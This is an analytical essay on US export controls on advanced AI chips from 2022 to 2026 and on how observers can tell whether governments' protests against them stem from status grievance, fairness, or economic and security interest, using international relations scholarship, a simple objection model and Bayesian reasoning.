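# Telling status grievance apart from economic and security interest in objections to AI controls

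## AI controls and the objections they meet

Compute controls are government limits on which countries or firms can buy advanced AI chips or use them remotely. The United States has imposed them on China since October 2022 and has extended some to other countries. The governments affected often complain of unfair treatment and lost business in the same statement. The state-run newspaper Global Times reports an example in *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). Asked on 4 June 2026 about an American move to close gaps in the chip rules, Chinese Ministry of Commerce spokesperson He Yongqian said the US had abused export controls on a pretext of national security and had seriously damaged Chinese enterprises. The spokesperson urged the US to "stop its discriminatory measures against China".

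In the answer, He Yongqian complained of both damage to enterprises and discrimination, without indicating how much each mattered. An accountant could estimate the damage to enterprises, but discrimination is a complaint about how one country treats another, and a government can make it about a rule that costs its companies nothing. To weigh such complaints, an outside observer would need to isolate *status grievance*, an objection to being ranked or treated as inferior, over and above any loss of wealth or safety. The rest of the objection may come from *material interest*, which here means economic and security interest taken together.

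### Why chips, and how a control works

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers while the model processes text or images. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, which developers do on specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. The Washington think tank CSIS reports in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on roughly 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. The same kinds of chip run the finished model for its users, so a country short of chips is limited both in what AI it can train and in how widely it can use AI.

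Chips are also easier to control than software, which anyone can copy. They are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and they are expensive. CSIS estimates that 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each.

The usual AI control is the export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, lists the chips it controls, and a seller must get its permission before shipping them to certain destinations. Officials are expected to refuse applications under a "presumption of denial", but under "case-by-case review" they weigh each application and may approve it. The US also claims authority over many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a sale between two companies outside the US can still need an American licence.

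A Chinese company can also get computing power without importing chips, by renting time over the internet on chips in a Malaysian data centre. The newest US rule addresses this kind of rental.

### The US measures from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced computing chips, chipmaking equipment and uses in supercomputers. A year later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended them to chips that Nvidia had modified to fit under the 2022 limits. From November 2023 a seller also needed a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself was located elsewhere. BIS restated that requirement in guidance of 31 May 2026, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explained in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. He Yongqian's complaint four days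 later was probably about this guidance.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, one of the Biden administration's last acts, covered the whole world. It sorted countries into three tiers:

- Tier 1 held 18 close allies and chip-industry partners, among them Britain, Japan and Taiwan. They could buy advanced chips more or less freely.
- Tier 2 held most of the world, including India, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore and Yemen. Poland was there too, over its government's protests. These countries faced caps.
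- Tier 3 held China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under a US arms embargo, with a presumption of denial.

Each tier-2 country had a basic cap of 49,901 H100s, or their equivalent in other chips, in total through 2027. Purchases of up to 1,699 H100-equivalents needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. A tier-2 company that met strict security requirements could apply for a separate authorisation, whose limit rose to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. American cloud companies had to keep at least half of their AI computing in the US and could put no more than 7% in any single tier-2 country.

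Because BIS set the cap in computing power, newer chips would have used it up faster. CSIS converts the 50,000 H100s into about 22,000 of Nvidia's later B200s, or 13,200 GB300s. That fixed total falls further behind what the leading companies own every year. CSIS understood the cap as meant to keep tier-2 countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule placed at 10²⁶ operations for a training run, ten times the level of GPT-4's generation.

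The losses would have been very uneven, and a country's tier was a poor guide to whether it would lose anything. CSIS expected Malaysia to suffer most, since its data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027. But some tier-2 countries in the Middle East and Central Asia stood to gain, because they had previously needed a licence for any purchase and the new rule opened ways to buy without one.

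In the end the rule put little burden on anyone. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That same month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The decision came amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

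Two other decisions concerned particular chips for China. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, for the Chinese market to stay within the earlier limits. The US government began requiring a licence for it in April 2025, which stopped sales, then said in July 2025 that it would grant licences. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the much more powerful H200, its equivalents and lesser chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on conditions that included the chip already being on sale in the US.

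BIS filed the latest measure, a new rule, on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. According to the agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

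"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, which is small for an AI data centre. Linked data centres count as one. Data centres already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence.

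Under the second part of the rule, exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule describes these countries as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", as Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, meaning a risk that chips will pass from a permitted buyer to a forbidden one. Companies with headquarters in the US are exempt if they file monthly reports. An American cloud company that files them can therefore bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company has to apply for one. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or further licence rules.

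Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, pointed out to Brazilian readers that a licence requirement is not a ban, but warned that the rule could affect the federal government's purchase of a supercomputer. The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

China's foreign ministry responded on 17 November with another mixed complaint. Its spokesperson spoke of "long-arm jurisdiction" and unjustified suppression of China's high-tech industries, and also of harm to Chinese enterprises and supply chains, according to the state news agency Xinhua in *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

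### Limits that states agree on together

In all of these cases one government set a limit for others. A *restraint proposal* is a proposal for states to jointly limit or slow some AI development or use. For example, the US and China might agree that neither will train a model above a certain size without letting inspectors in. The proposer also accepts the limit, which takes effect only once the other side consents.

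China's protests did not stop the November rule from taking effect three days after its filing. A restraint proposal, by contrast, has to go through talks such as the US-China summits of 2026, where either government can end the matter by refusing. Even after signing, a reluctant government can cheat, or withdraw when the agreement becomes burdensome. The proposer therefore has to care about why the other side is reluctant, which a government imposing an export control may not have to do.

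Joint limits can still treat the parties unequally. Suppose every state agreed to freeze its largest training runs at today's level. The same rule would apply to all of them, but whoever is ahead today would stay ahead. A state further back might object to the income and military capability it would forgo, and it might also object to making its lower rank permanent. Its diplomats could call the freeze "unfair" in either case.

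### What a wrong diagnosis costs

If a government objects mainly to its rank, the other side can change the form of the limit or the procedure behind it. It can drop a label, consult before announcing, or publish criteria that apply to everyone. For example, the US could explain why Brazil is on the November list without giving up any chips. The rule groups Brazil with four Southeast Asian data-centre hubs and gives no reason, according to *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) in the newsletter The Brazilian Report, which could only guess that the reason was a project under construction at the port of Pecém.

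Material losses call for a more substantial remedy: compensation, access to computing by another route, or a guarantee that the limit will not leave the country exposed to a rival. Malaysia gives an idea of the sums involved. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country attracted RM123.5 billion of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and that investors and lenders were reassessing their risks after the November rule. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would let the US require American companies to send the chips they make in Malaysia only to the US. But he refused any condition that would stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and producing for their own markets, according to *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (The Straits Times, 2026). Days later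 he sent two ministers to meet chipmakers, and tens of thousands of jobs could be affected, according to the same newspaper's *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026).

If American officials mistook an objection to such losses for hurt pride, they might offer a *face-saving concession*, a change in a limit's form or wording but not its material effect. They could delete the phrase about diversion risk and praise Malaysia as a trusted partner but keep the licence requirement. A bank deciding whether to lend to a data centre in Johor would face the same risk as before. The objections would continue, and officials who thought they had dealt with them might conclude that Malaysia was arguing in bad faith.

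The opposite mistake is to answer a complaint about status with more chips. Under the Diffusion Rule, a single tier-2 company could in principle have reached 320,000 H100-equivalents, more than six times the basic cap for its whole country, and the country would still have been in tier 2. If its government objected to the tier itself, the extra chips would not have resolved the complaint, and the US would have shipped hardware it has no practical way of getting back. CSIS thought such complaints were likely even from countries with little prospect of competing in AI, because telling a country that it may not try is different from telling it that it was never going to win. CSIS did not test this forecast of how governments would react.

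Trying a change of form first is often sensible, but such changes are not always easy to make. The list of five countries may insult the countries on it, but BIS also uses it to target the places where it expects diversion. To stop singling them out, BIS would have to extend the licence requirement to many more countries or drop it. And if complaints of insult reliably win concessions, governments with purely commercial complaints will start making them too.

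A government that offers both remedies at once avoids choosing between them, but it has to make both concessions in full and cannot learn whether one would have been enough. When the US abandoned the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it dropped the tiers and the caps together. That decision does not show whether the protesting allies would have settled for a bigger cap in the same tier or a better tier with the same cap.

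## Status, fairness, security and economic interest as separate motives

A government protesting AI controls may want income, safety, a better rank or a fairer rule, and its motive determines whether it would prefer a bigger cap or a better tier. Real governments usually have several of these motives at once, so the clearest way to define each one is to imagine a case in which it occurs alone.

### Economic interest, security interest and dependence

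Economic interest is a government's concern for its country's income, jobs and investment. Suppose states agreed to fund inspections with a flat levy on each advanced chip, wherever it runs. Malaysia's data centres would earn a little less, but Malaysia would rank no lower than before, it would pay the same rate as everyone else, and no rival would become more dangerous. If Malaysian officials objected, their motive would therefore be economic.

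Security interest is a government's concern for its ability to resist attack or coercion. If two rival governments agreed to limit the size of the models they train, and neither had planned to exceed the limit, neither would lose income and both would face the same restriction. One might still object because it could not check whether the other was cheating. Inspections, rather than compensation, would address that objection.

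Buying chips from abroad creates a security interest too, because the seller's government can stop the sales, as the US did with the H20 in April 2025. A government that fears another halt will want a stockpile, a second supplier or its own factories. A government can also have a status grievance about depending on a foreign supplier, because it dislikes having to ask permission.

Fear of dependence and resentment of it can occur separately. American AI companies rely on factories in Taiwan for most of their advanced chips, and American officials worry that a war could shut those factories, but hardly anyone in Washington feels that the arrangement places the US beneath Taiwan. A government with a ten-year stockpile of chips has little to fear from a cutoff but could still resent having to apply to a foreign government for chips. Building a domestic chip industry would relieve both feelings,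 so the decision to build one is poor evidence of either.

### Status as a shared belief about rank

Paul, Larson and Wohlforth, in *Status in World Politics* (2014), define status as "collective beliefs about a given state's ranking on valued attributes". These attributes include wealth, military strength, culture, population, political organisation and diplomatic influence. Status depends on what other states believe, so it can't be calculated from the attributes themselves. After the Second World War, France and the Chinese government that later moved to Taiwan received vetoes in the UN Security Council. Paul and colleagues attribute this to how the existing great powers treated the two countries, not to their material strength.

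A state has high status when others think highly of it and each knows that the rest do too. They show this through deference, which means giving way without being forced to.

In a 2019 review of Jonathan Renshon's book *Fighting for Status* (Levy, Barnhart and colleagues, *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23*), Barry O'Neill proposed a stricter definition of status. He said that members of a group rank one another on valued attributes, esteem and defer to higher-ranked members more, and think they deserve it. O'Neill tests parts of the definition by looking for something that lacks only that part. For example, celebrities have a ranking that everyone knows about, but people do not necessarily esteem them. Celebrity does not seem to be status in the relevant sense, so esteem belongs in the definition.

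O'Neill also separates status from power. Power works through an identifiable action by its holder, while status works in less specific ways. The US uses power when it blocks a shipment of chips to Malaysia. If Malaysian regulators copied American AI safety rules without any threat or reward, because they thought American judgement deserved to be followed, they would be deferring to American status.

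A tier in an American regulation is one government's classification, so by these definitions it is not status until other states share the belief behind it. The definitions seem too narrow for complaints about export controls. *Taking interaction seriously*, an article in the European Journal of International Relations, similarly argues that status research in general concentrates on collective beliefs and so fails to account properly for differences in status that arise in dealings between two states. The November 2026 rule's exemption for American companies puts their Brazilian competitors in an inferior role, even if no third country notices.

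*Respect and disrespect in international politics* (2011) defines respect, which the Brazilian side might feel it lacks, as treatment that matches an actor's own sense of its importance and worth. A government can therefore have a status grievance about how another state treats it, as well as about what the world thinks of it.

Suppose a small tier-2 country would never have bought enough chips to need a licence, and investors ignored the tiers. The country would lose no chips and no money. If its government still objected to being in the second tier of a public list, the objection would probably be about status alone.

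### Standing and membership

The common definition of status covers both standing, which is a place in a ranking, such as third or thirtieth, and membership in a group, such as the great powers or the G7. MacDonald and Parent, in *The Status of Status in World Politics* (2021), reviewed four books on status and concluded that the definition their field had settled on conceals "critical contradictions between standing and membership".

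Part of the difficulty is that a state can gain standing only if another falls relative to it. Membership is not scarce in this way, since a club can admit a new member without expelling anyone, although it loses its distinction if it admits everybody.

The Diffusion Rule's tiers both ranked countries and grouped them, so a country could have objected to its rank or to being left out of a group. The rule put Poland in tier 2 and Britain in tier 1, though both belong to NATO. A Polish minister who said "we are an ally, and this is the allies' list" would be complaining about membership. One who said "our technology industry is stronger than that of some countries above us" would be complaining about rank. If the US had responded by moving one of those countries down to tier 2, Poland would have risen relative to that country but would still have been excluded from tier 1.

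*The Belligerent Bear*, an article in International Security, reports that after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, public discourse in the US increasingly recognised Russia as a great power, while Russia's status within the G-8 fell. Any claim that the annexation raised or lowered Russia's status therefore needs to specify the audience.

Scholars also disagree about whether the valued attributes are "the impressive means states possess" or "the virtuous ends they pursue", as MacDonald and Parent complain in a passage quoted in Beaumont's *Rational Illusions* (2025). The American lists mix the two. Tier 3 put China, one of the two leading AI powers, with North Korea. The November 2026 list is based on diversion risk, which is a judgement of a country's reliability and has little to do with its AI capability. A government can accept that it is behind in AI and still object to being called unreliable.

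### Equity

Equity is the demand that costs and benefits be shared by a fair rule, regardless of rank. People disagree about what makes a rule fair. *What's Fair in International Politics?* (2020) points out that scholars of international relations usually take fairness to mean equality, where everyone receives the same outcome. The published version contrasts this with equity in a narrower sense, where unequal rewards are fair if they are proportional to each party's contribution.

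American presidents have complained for years that NATO allies do not pay their share of defence costs. The US leads NATO, so low rank can hardly explain the complaint, although money clearly plays a part. Money would also be an unlikely motive if Japan, safely in tier 1, had asked the US to promote Poland because Poland met every published condition. Japan would have gained no chips, and its own place would have become slightly less exclusive. A wish to see the rule applied consistently would explain the request, unless Japan wanted a favour from Poland.

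Brian Rathbun, Nina Srinivasan Rathbun and Caleb Pomeroy examine the difference between seeking status and seeking equity in *No Fair! Distinguishing Between the Pursuit of Status and Equity in International Relations* (2022). An earlier title, listed on USC Dornsife's *Brian Rathbun* page, named German foreign policy under Wilhelm II and public opinion in present-day Russia as cases. The distinction suggests testing how a state responds to a rule that treats every state alike. A state that wants equity should accept the rule, but one that wants status may be dissatisfied because it may want to rank above others.

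The 1905 dispute over Morocco shows why the test needs care. France tried to increase its hold over North Africa without consulting Germany, and German leaders threatened war. Joslyn Barnhart, in the roundtable with Levy and colleagues, says Germany had no interest in acquiring Morocco. German leaders wanted the recognition that Britain and France gave each other, which looks like a demand for equal treatment. It also meant superiority over other states, because German leaders wanted a place in the small group of world powers and were not proposing that every state with an opinion on Morocco be consulted.

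The same ambiguity could arise in talks about AI. If China demanded an equal say with the US over a limit on training runs, it might want a fair procedure or recognition as one of two powers entitled to decide. Asking whether China would accept the same say for India and Brazil could help distinguish these motives, but a refusal would still be hard to interpret, since Chinese negotiators might think that a larger group would never agree.

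A government's acceptance of a rule can also mislead. *The distinctiveness of relational equality* (Cass, 2024) explains that philosophers distinguish equal shares of a good from the absence of a social hierarchy. A government that objects to being placed below others, but has no wish to be above them, would be content with a rule that ranked nobody. It would then pass the test for equity even though its complaint was about status. The US could separate the two motives by giving tier-2 countries the same chip allowance as tier 1 but keeping the tiers. A government that cared about hierarchy would still have reason to object, while one that cared only about its share would not.

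Some research on status includes fairness in its definition of status dissatisfaction. Jack Levy, introducing the roundtable, describes joint work with Andrew Greve that defined status dissatisfaction as the gap between the benefits a state receives from the international system and those it thinks it deserves. A state that contributes to a common project and thinks it gets too little in return has such a gap, whatever its rank. A study using this measure could therefore report a status grievance when the state only wanted its fair share of the benefits.

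### Humiliation and disappointment

A government is disappointed when it gets less than it hoped for, and humiliated when another state publicly treats it as having lower status than it thinks it deserves. According to Levy's summary, Barnhart argued in earlier work that publicly humiliating events and acts of disrespect produce anger and other strong emotions, and that states are then particularly likely to compete for status.

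A fire at a chip factory that delays an order by a year disappoints the buyer but doesn't humiliate it. A buyer can also be humiliated without losing any chips, for example if the US approves its whole order on the same day that an American official mocks its government on television as untrustworthy.

Refusals are harder to classify because they can both disappoint a government and insult it. A government placed in tier 2 might have expected tier 1 because its officials misread signals from Washington. It would be disappointed, but it might not feel insulted if the US explained the criteria and applied them to everyone. Another government might have expected tier 2 and still thought it deserved better. It would not be surprised when the list came out, but it could feel humiliated.

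A country can have a status grievance without feeling humiliated. Renshon's theory explains conflict over status through changes in beliefs and does not depend on anger. A foreign ministry may calmly conclude that its country ranks too low and set out to change that over twenty years. So calm language does not rule out a concern with status. Anger may also have an economic cause, such as a large financial loss.

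### Status as an end and as a means

States can want status for its own sake or for what it brings. The *Introduction* (2017) to Renshon's book calls status more than the "everyday currency of international relations", and the comparison to currency fits status that is wanted for what it brings. A state thought to lead in AI may attract investors, engineers and allies, and other governments may defer to it in disputes.

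A government wants status at least partly as an end if it would still want a higher rank knowing that no investment, allies or influence would follow. Deference is harder to classify because it is part of having status. A government that enjoys deference as acknowledgement wants status as an end, while one that plans to use deference to win a trade dispute wants status as a means.

Complaints that sound alike can have different motives. If Malaysian officials object to the phrase about diversion risk because banks will charge more to lend to data centres in Johor, the complaint is about a label but the motive is economic. The complaint would be a status grievance only if officials still objected after someone had guaranteed the loans. Mukherjee (2022), in *Rising powers and their desire for status*, proposes that rising powers often make material sacrifices to be treated as equals, as one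 would expect if they wanted status partly for its own sake.

Sacrifice is weaker evidence of a status motive than it seems, though. Renshon found that states that start conflicts gain status on average, and Barnhart points out that an act that harms a state's interests in the short run may therefore serve them later. An observer who looked only at the immediate losses would mistake the pursuit of long-term interests for a matter of pride.

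A government's choice of words doesn't settle its motive either. On 24 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Sazonov, told fellow ministers that if Russia failed to protect Serbia it would "henceforth have to take second place among the Powers". Renshon, using other evidence too, reads the Russian position as mostly about status, with very little of material value at stake. Levy and William Mulligan read it as fear of losing a reputation for resolve, and with it influence in the Balkans and the balance of power. Renshon defines reputation as a judgement of past behaviour that people use to predict future behaviour. A state with a reputation for backing down will probably face more demands, which is a security problem. The day after the meeting, Sazonov reported to the tsar that Russia's only aim was to prevent Austrian dominance in the Balkans, and said little about honour.

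A government may also pursue status only because its voters care about it. Beaumont gives the example of Britain, which called itself a "leader of nuclear disarmament" while acquiring a new nuclear weapons system. Few other countries accepted this claim, but it helped the government justify the weapons to supporters who disliked them. If a minister tries to win an election by denouncing a chip rule as an insult, the voters may value status for its own sake while the minister wants only their votes. Dropping the insulting label might still end the protest, because the minister could no longer campaign on it.

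### The argument that status and interest cannot be separated

These distinctions would be useless in practice if rank and material interest were always bound together. The argument that they are goes as follows:

1. Rank brings material goods. Among individuals, status affects access to income, education and health, according to Russell Sage Foundation's *New Journal Issue*, and a high-ranking state can similarly attract investment and allies.
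2. Material goods bring rank. Wealth and military strength are among the attributes by which states judge one another. Robert Gilpin, a realist scholar, went further and called prestige "the reputation for power", as Yu (2025), in *Remeasuring Status in the International Relations*, recounts.
3. A claim to rank is usually a claim to rights with material value. *Status, stratified rights, and accommodation in international relations* describes accommodating a state's status as sending signals that its claims to such rights are valid. A permanent seat on the Security Council, for example, comes with a veto. E-International Relations' *Social Closure and International Society*, a review of a book on exclusive clubs of states, likewise attributes exclusion to both material advantage and ideas.
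4. Therefore, whatever changes a state's rank also changes its material prospects, and the reverse.
5. Nobody can observe a state's motives directly, so an observer has to infer them from behaviour.
6. If rank and material prospects always change together, no behaviour can show which of them a state is responding to.

It would follow that no observer can tell a status grievance from a material one, and perhaps that the question has no answer.

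Rank and material goods are linked, but that does not mean they always change together. Yu measured states' material and institutional attributes separately from their diplomatic recognition, using more than 1,500 country-year observations between 1960 and 2015, and found distinct but correlated dimensions. Marina Duque's book on status, which measures recognition through the network of embassies, also starts from mismatches between states' resources and their international standing, according to a review published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo. The Diffusion Rule would have produced another mismatch, because it would have made chips easier to get for some countries in the Middle East and Central Asia while publicly placing them in the second tier.

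An observer can separate a state's material and status motives if its material loss and its loss of rank don't always change together. Suppose a limit causes a material loss *M* and a loss of rank *S*, and the strength of the state's objection is *aM* + *bS*, where *a* and *b* are how much the state cares about each loss. If *S* were always *k* times *M*, the objection would equal (*a* + *bk*)*M*, and an observer could learn only the total *a* + *bk*. This is the strongest form of the inseparability argument. But if the US makes one offer that changes *S* and leaves *M* alone, an observer can work out *b* from the change in the objection. This works even if the state has both motives throughout, as long as it responds differently to an offer of rank than to an offer of chips.

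The formula assumes that the two losses add up, and they may not. Suppose a government's objection scores 10 out of 10, falls to 9 if the US lifts the cap, falls to 9 if the US removes the tier, and falls to 0 if the US does both. Then there is no correct answer to what share of the objection comes from status, because eight of the ten points disappear only when the US makes both changes. American negotiators would still know that they have to offer both.

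An offer that changes only one thing is harder to find. Removing the phrase about diversion risk might lead banks to lend more cheaply in Johor, and the offer would then change Malaysia's material prospects as well as how it is treated. An observer would have to check whether loan terms had changed before attributing a softer Malaysian position to status.

Many scholars attribute a policy to status if it makes no sense as a pursuit of wealth or safety. Beaumont accepts this inference in blatant cases, such as states that acquire aircraft carriers and leave them to rust at the docks, but considers it weak elsewhere because some other explanation may have been overlooked. A ministry may protest against a harmless chip rule because an official misread it, or because protesting is routine. To support a claim about status, an observer needs some sign that the protest grows or shrinks when the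 state's rank or treatment changes.

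## What each motive predicts

Most protests against AI controls don't show which motive is behind them, because controls that rank a country low usually cost it money as well. If the US put a country on a public list of unreliable buyers and halved its chip supply, that country's government would protest whether it cared about income, safety, rank or fair rules. This is *observational equivalence*, where two explanations predict the same behaviour, so seeing it favours neither.

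Even people close to a dispute can disagree about the motive. In 1934, after twelve years under treaties that held it to a smaller navy than America's, Japan was demanding one of equal size. Matsudaira Tsuneo, Japan's ambassador to Britain, told an American negotiator that the hostility really came from resentment at a 1924 US law banning Japanese immigration. *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936* (Oh, 2025) reports that President Roosevelt thought this was "nothing more or less than a smoke screen". Officers who wanted ships for a future war would have made the same demand as citizens who felt branded as inferior.

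*Reputation and Status as Motives for War* (Dafoe, Renshon and Huth, 2014) explains why such disagreements are hard to settle. Leaders have reasons to misrepresent their motives, and selection effects distort the record. For example, if American officials avoid insulting the governments they expect to react worst, the governments they do insult will be unusually hard to offend. A study of only those governments would underestimate how much status matters.

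### A model of an objection

The formula *aM* + *bS* treated all material loss as one quantity. Splitting it into economic loss *E* and loss of security *D*, and allowing losses to reinforce each other, gives the strength of an objection as

*O* = *aE* + *cD* + *bS* + *gES*

As before, *S* is the loss of rank and the weights show how much the government cares about each loss. The last term is an interaction, which changes the objection only when the government loses both money and rank. If *g* is positive, losing rank makes the lost money harder to bear. It could also be negative, because a government already objecting strongly about money may have little room to object more about rank. A fuller model would add a term for unfairness and more interactions.

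The weights still cannot be recovered if the losses always occur in the same proportion. For example, if *S* is always 2*E*, and security and the interaction are left out, then a government that cares only about money (*a* = 6, *b* = 0), one that cares only about rank (*a* = 0, *b* = 3) and one that cares about both (*a* = 2, *b* = 2) all object with strength 6*E*. We could not tell them apart even after observing a thousand protests.

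The full model has the same problem. If each control imposes either one unit of every loss or none, the observer learns only the total *a* + *c* + *b* + *g* and cannot work out the four separate numbers from it, which statisticians call perfect collinearity.

Real losses seldom match so exactly, but when they nearly match, a few unusual cases can determine the estimate. If 48 of 50 countries lost both chips and rank, the estimate of *b* would depend heavily on the other two. If one of those two was holding an election that month, its campaign speeches would be counted as sensitivity to rank.

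### A two-by-two example

The remedy is to find cases where a state suffers one loss without the other. A *binding limit* is one low enough to stop a state from getting something it would otherwise obtain. A limit may or may not be binding, and the government imposing it may or may not announce that the other state ranks low, which gives four situations. The invented scores below show, on a scale from 0 to 10, how strongly three imaginary governments would object in each situation, with any danger from rivals held constant.

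| Situation (invented scores) | Government A | Government B | Government C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit not binding, no low rank announced | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Limit binding, no low rank announced | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Limit not binding, low rank announced | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Limit binding, low rank announced | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The score of 1 in the top row represents routine grumbling. For Government A, a binding limit alone adds 4 − 1 = 3 points, and a low rank alone adds 3 − 1 = 2. If the two effects just added up, the bottom score would be 1 + 3 + 2 = 6. It is 9, so the interaction is 9 − 6 = 3.

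For Government B the limit adds 7 points, the rank adds 1 and the interaction is zero. Government C has the reverse pattern. An observer who saw only the top and bottom rows, as usually happens with real controls, could not tell the three governments apart.

Because low rank and the limit interact, status has no single share of the 8-point rise in Government A's objection. Low rank alone adds 2 points, or 25% of the rise. But if the US withdrew the low rank and kept the limit, the objection would fall from 9 to 4, which is 5 points, or about 63% of the rise. If it lifted the limit and kept the low rank, the objection would fall by 6 points. Withdrawing the low rank would therefore reduce the objection by nearly as much, without releasing any chips.

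The size of an interaction depends on the scale, though, and diplomatic protest has no natural unit. Scores of 1, 4, 2 and 8, in the order of the table, give an interaction of 8 − 4 − 2 + 1 = 3. But a binding limit always multiplies these scores by four and a low rank always doubles them, so there is no interaction on a proportional scale. Claims about whether an effect exists are therefore safer than claims about its share.

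Status grievance also depends on who learns of the low rank. Dafoe and colleagues point out that status depends critically on public observation, and that a humiliation does much less damage when the people who saw it don't know whether others did. A confidential letter placing a country in a lower tier should therefore provoke less status grievance than a published list, even if the limits on chips are the same.

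No country is likely to pass through all four situations while everything else stays the same. A tier-2 country too small to reach its cap under the Diffusion Rule would belong in the third row, and a country whose licences American officials quietly delayed would belong in the second. But a comparison of those two countries would also reflect every other difference between them, just as a comparison of one country at two dates would reflect whatever else changed in between.

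### How much a piece of evidence should count

Observers usually have a single event, such as a protest or a refusal, rather than four clean scores, and need to decide how far it should change their minds. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, multiplies the observer's starting odds by the *likelihood ratio*. This is the probability of the event if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true.

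If a government's main motive is equally likely to be status or material interest, the starting odds are 1 to 1. Suppose it then protests against a control that both ranks it low and costs it money. If such a protest has a 90% chance of happening under either motive, the likelihood ratio is 90/90 = 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 1. A furious protest doesn't change the odds either, unless fury is more likely under one motive than the other.

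Suppose the US restores the full chip supply but leaves the country on the list, and the government keeps protesting. Suppose also that the chance of continued protest is 60% if status is the main motive and 20% if material interest is. Because protest is three times as likely under the status motive, an observer who began with even odds would move to 3 to 1 for status, a probability of 75%. An observer who began with odds of 1 to 4 for status would move to 3 to 4, or about 43%, and would still think material interest more likely.

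The observer also has to count the opposite result. Had the protests stopped, the ratio would have been 40/80, and even odds would have become 2 to 1 against status. Someone who counts continuing protests but ignores the ones that died down will overestimate how often status is the motive. A second, independent event with a ratio of 3 would raise the odds to 9 to 1 in favor of status, but a ministry repeating the same statement the next day adds almost no evidence.

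These odds compare only two motives. If equity is a third possibility, equally likely at the start, and the chance of continued protest under it is also 60%, the probabilities become about 43% for status, 43% for equity and 14% for material interest. Status is still three times as likely as material interest, but it is now less likely than not. The overlooked explanations that Beaumont warns about can therefore make status seem more likely than it is.

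All of these percentages are guesses, and an observer who already knows what happened can choose ones that suit a favourite theory. The usual safeguard is to write down what each motive predicts before learning the outcome.

### Mukherjee's theory and research design

*Ascending Order* (2022), by Rohan Mukherjee, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, compares rival predictions in this way. The book's *institutional status theory* assumes that rising powers want recognition as equals of the great powers, as well as wealth and security. Under the theory, whether they cooperate with an international institution depends on two of the institution's features, which Mukherjee defined in LSE Review of Books' *Q&A with Dr Rohan Mukherjee on Ascending Order* (2023).

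*Openness* is how easily newcomers can become leaders of the institution. The UN Security Council is closed to new permanent members with a veto, while the International Monetary Fund ties votes to economic power and so leaves room for new leaders. *Procedural fairness* is how impartially the institution treats a rising power relative to the great powers. The UN General Assembly gives every country one vote, which makes it procedurally fairer than the Security Council.

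In the theory chapter, *Institutional Status Theory* (2022), Mukherjee derives four strategies from these features:

- If the institution is open and fair, the rising power cooperates, even with some rules that hurt its material interests.
- If it is closed but fair, the rising power tries to expand the criteria for leadership.
- If it is open but unfair, the rising power tries to reframe the rules.
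- If it is closed and unfair, the rising power challenges it, for example by breaking its rules or leaving.

A state with purely material motives would cooperate whenever the rules served its economic or security interests. The informative cases are therefore those where the two theories predict different behavior: an open and fair institution whose rules harm the state's material interests, or a closed and unfair one whose rules serve them. A treaty that permanently fixed which states could train the largest AI models would be closed, so the status theory would predict Indian objections even if no Indian company planned to train one.

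Mukherjee tested the theory by following one rising power at a time within one area of security, so that the country and the issue stayed the same while openness and fairness changed. The cases were the United States and the laws of naval war in the nineteenth century, Japan and naval arms control between the world wars, and India and nuclear weapons during the Cold War. For Japan and India, Mukherjee derived one set of expectations from material interests and another from the theory, then compared both with the negotiating record.

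*Japan and the Washington System in the Interwar Period* (2022) draws on sources that include secret Japanese cables deciphered by the US. On the material account, the growing American threat in the western Pacific gave Japan a reason to resist limits on its navy. But at the Washington Conference of 1921–22, Japan accepted tighter limits than Britain and the US did. Mukherjee concludes that it did so to keep its place among the "Big Three". The American immigration law of 1924 then convinced many Japanese moderates that the West would never treat Japan as an equal and strengthened the factions that wanted to leave the treaty.

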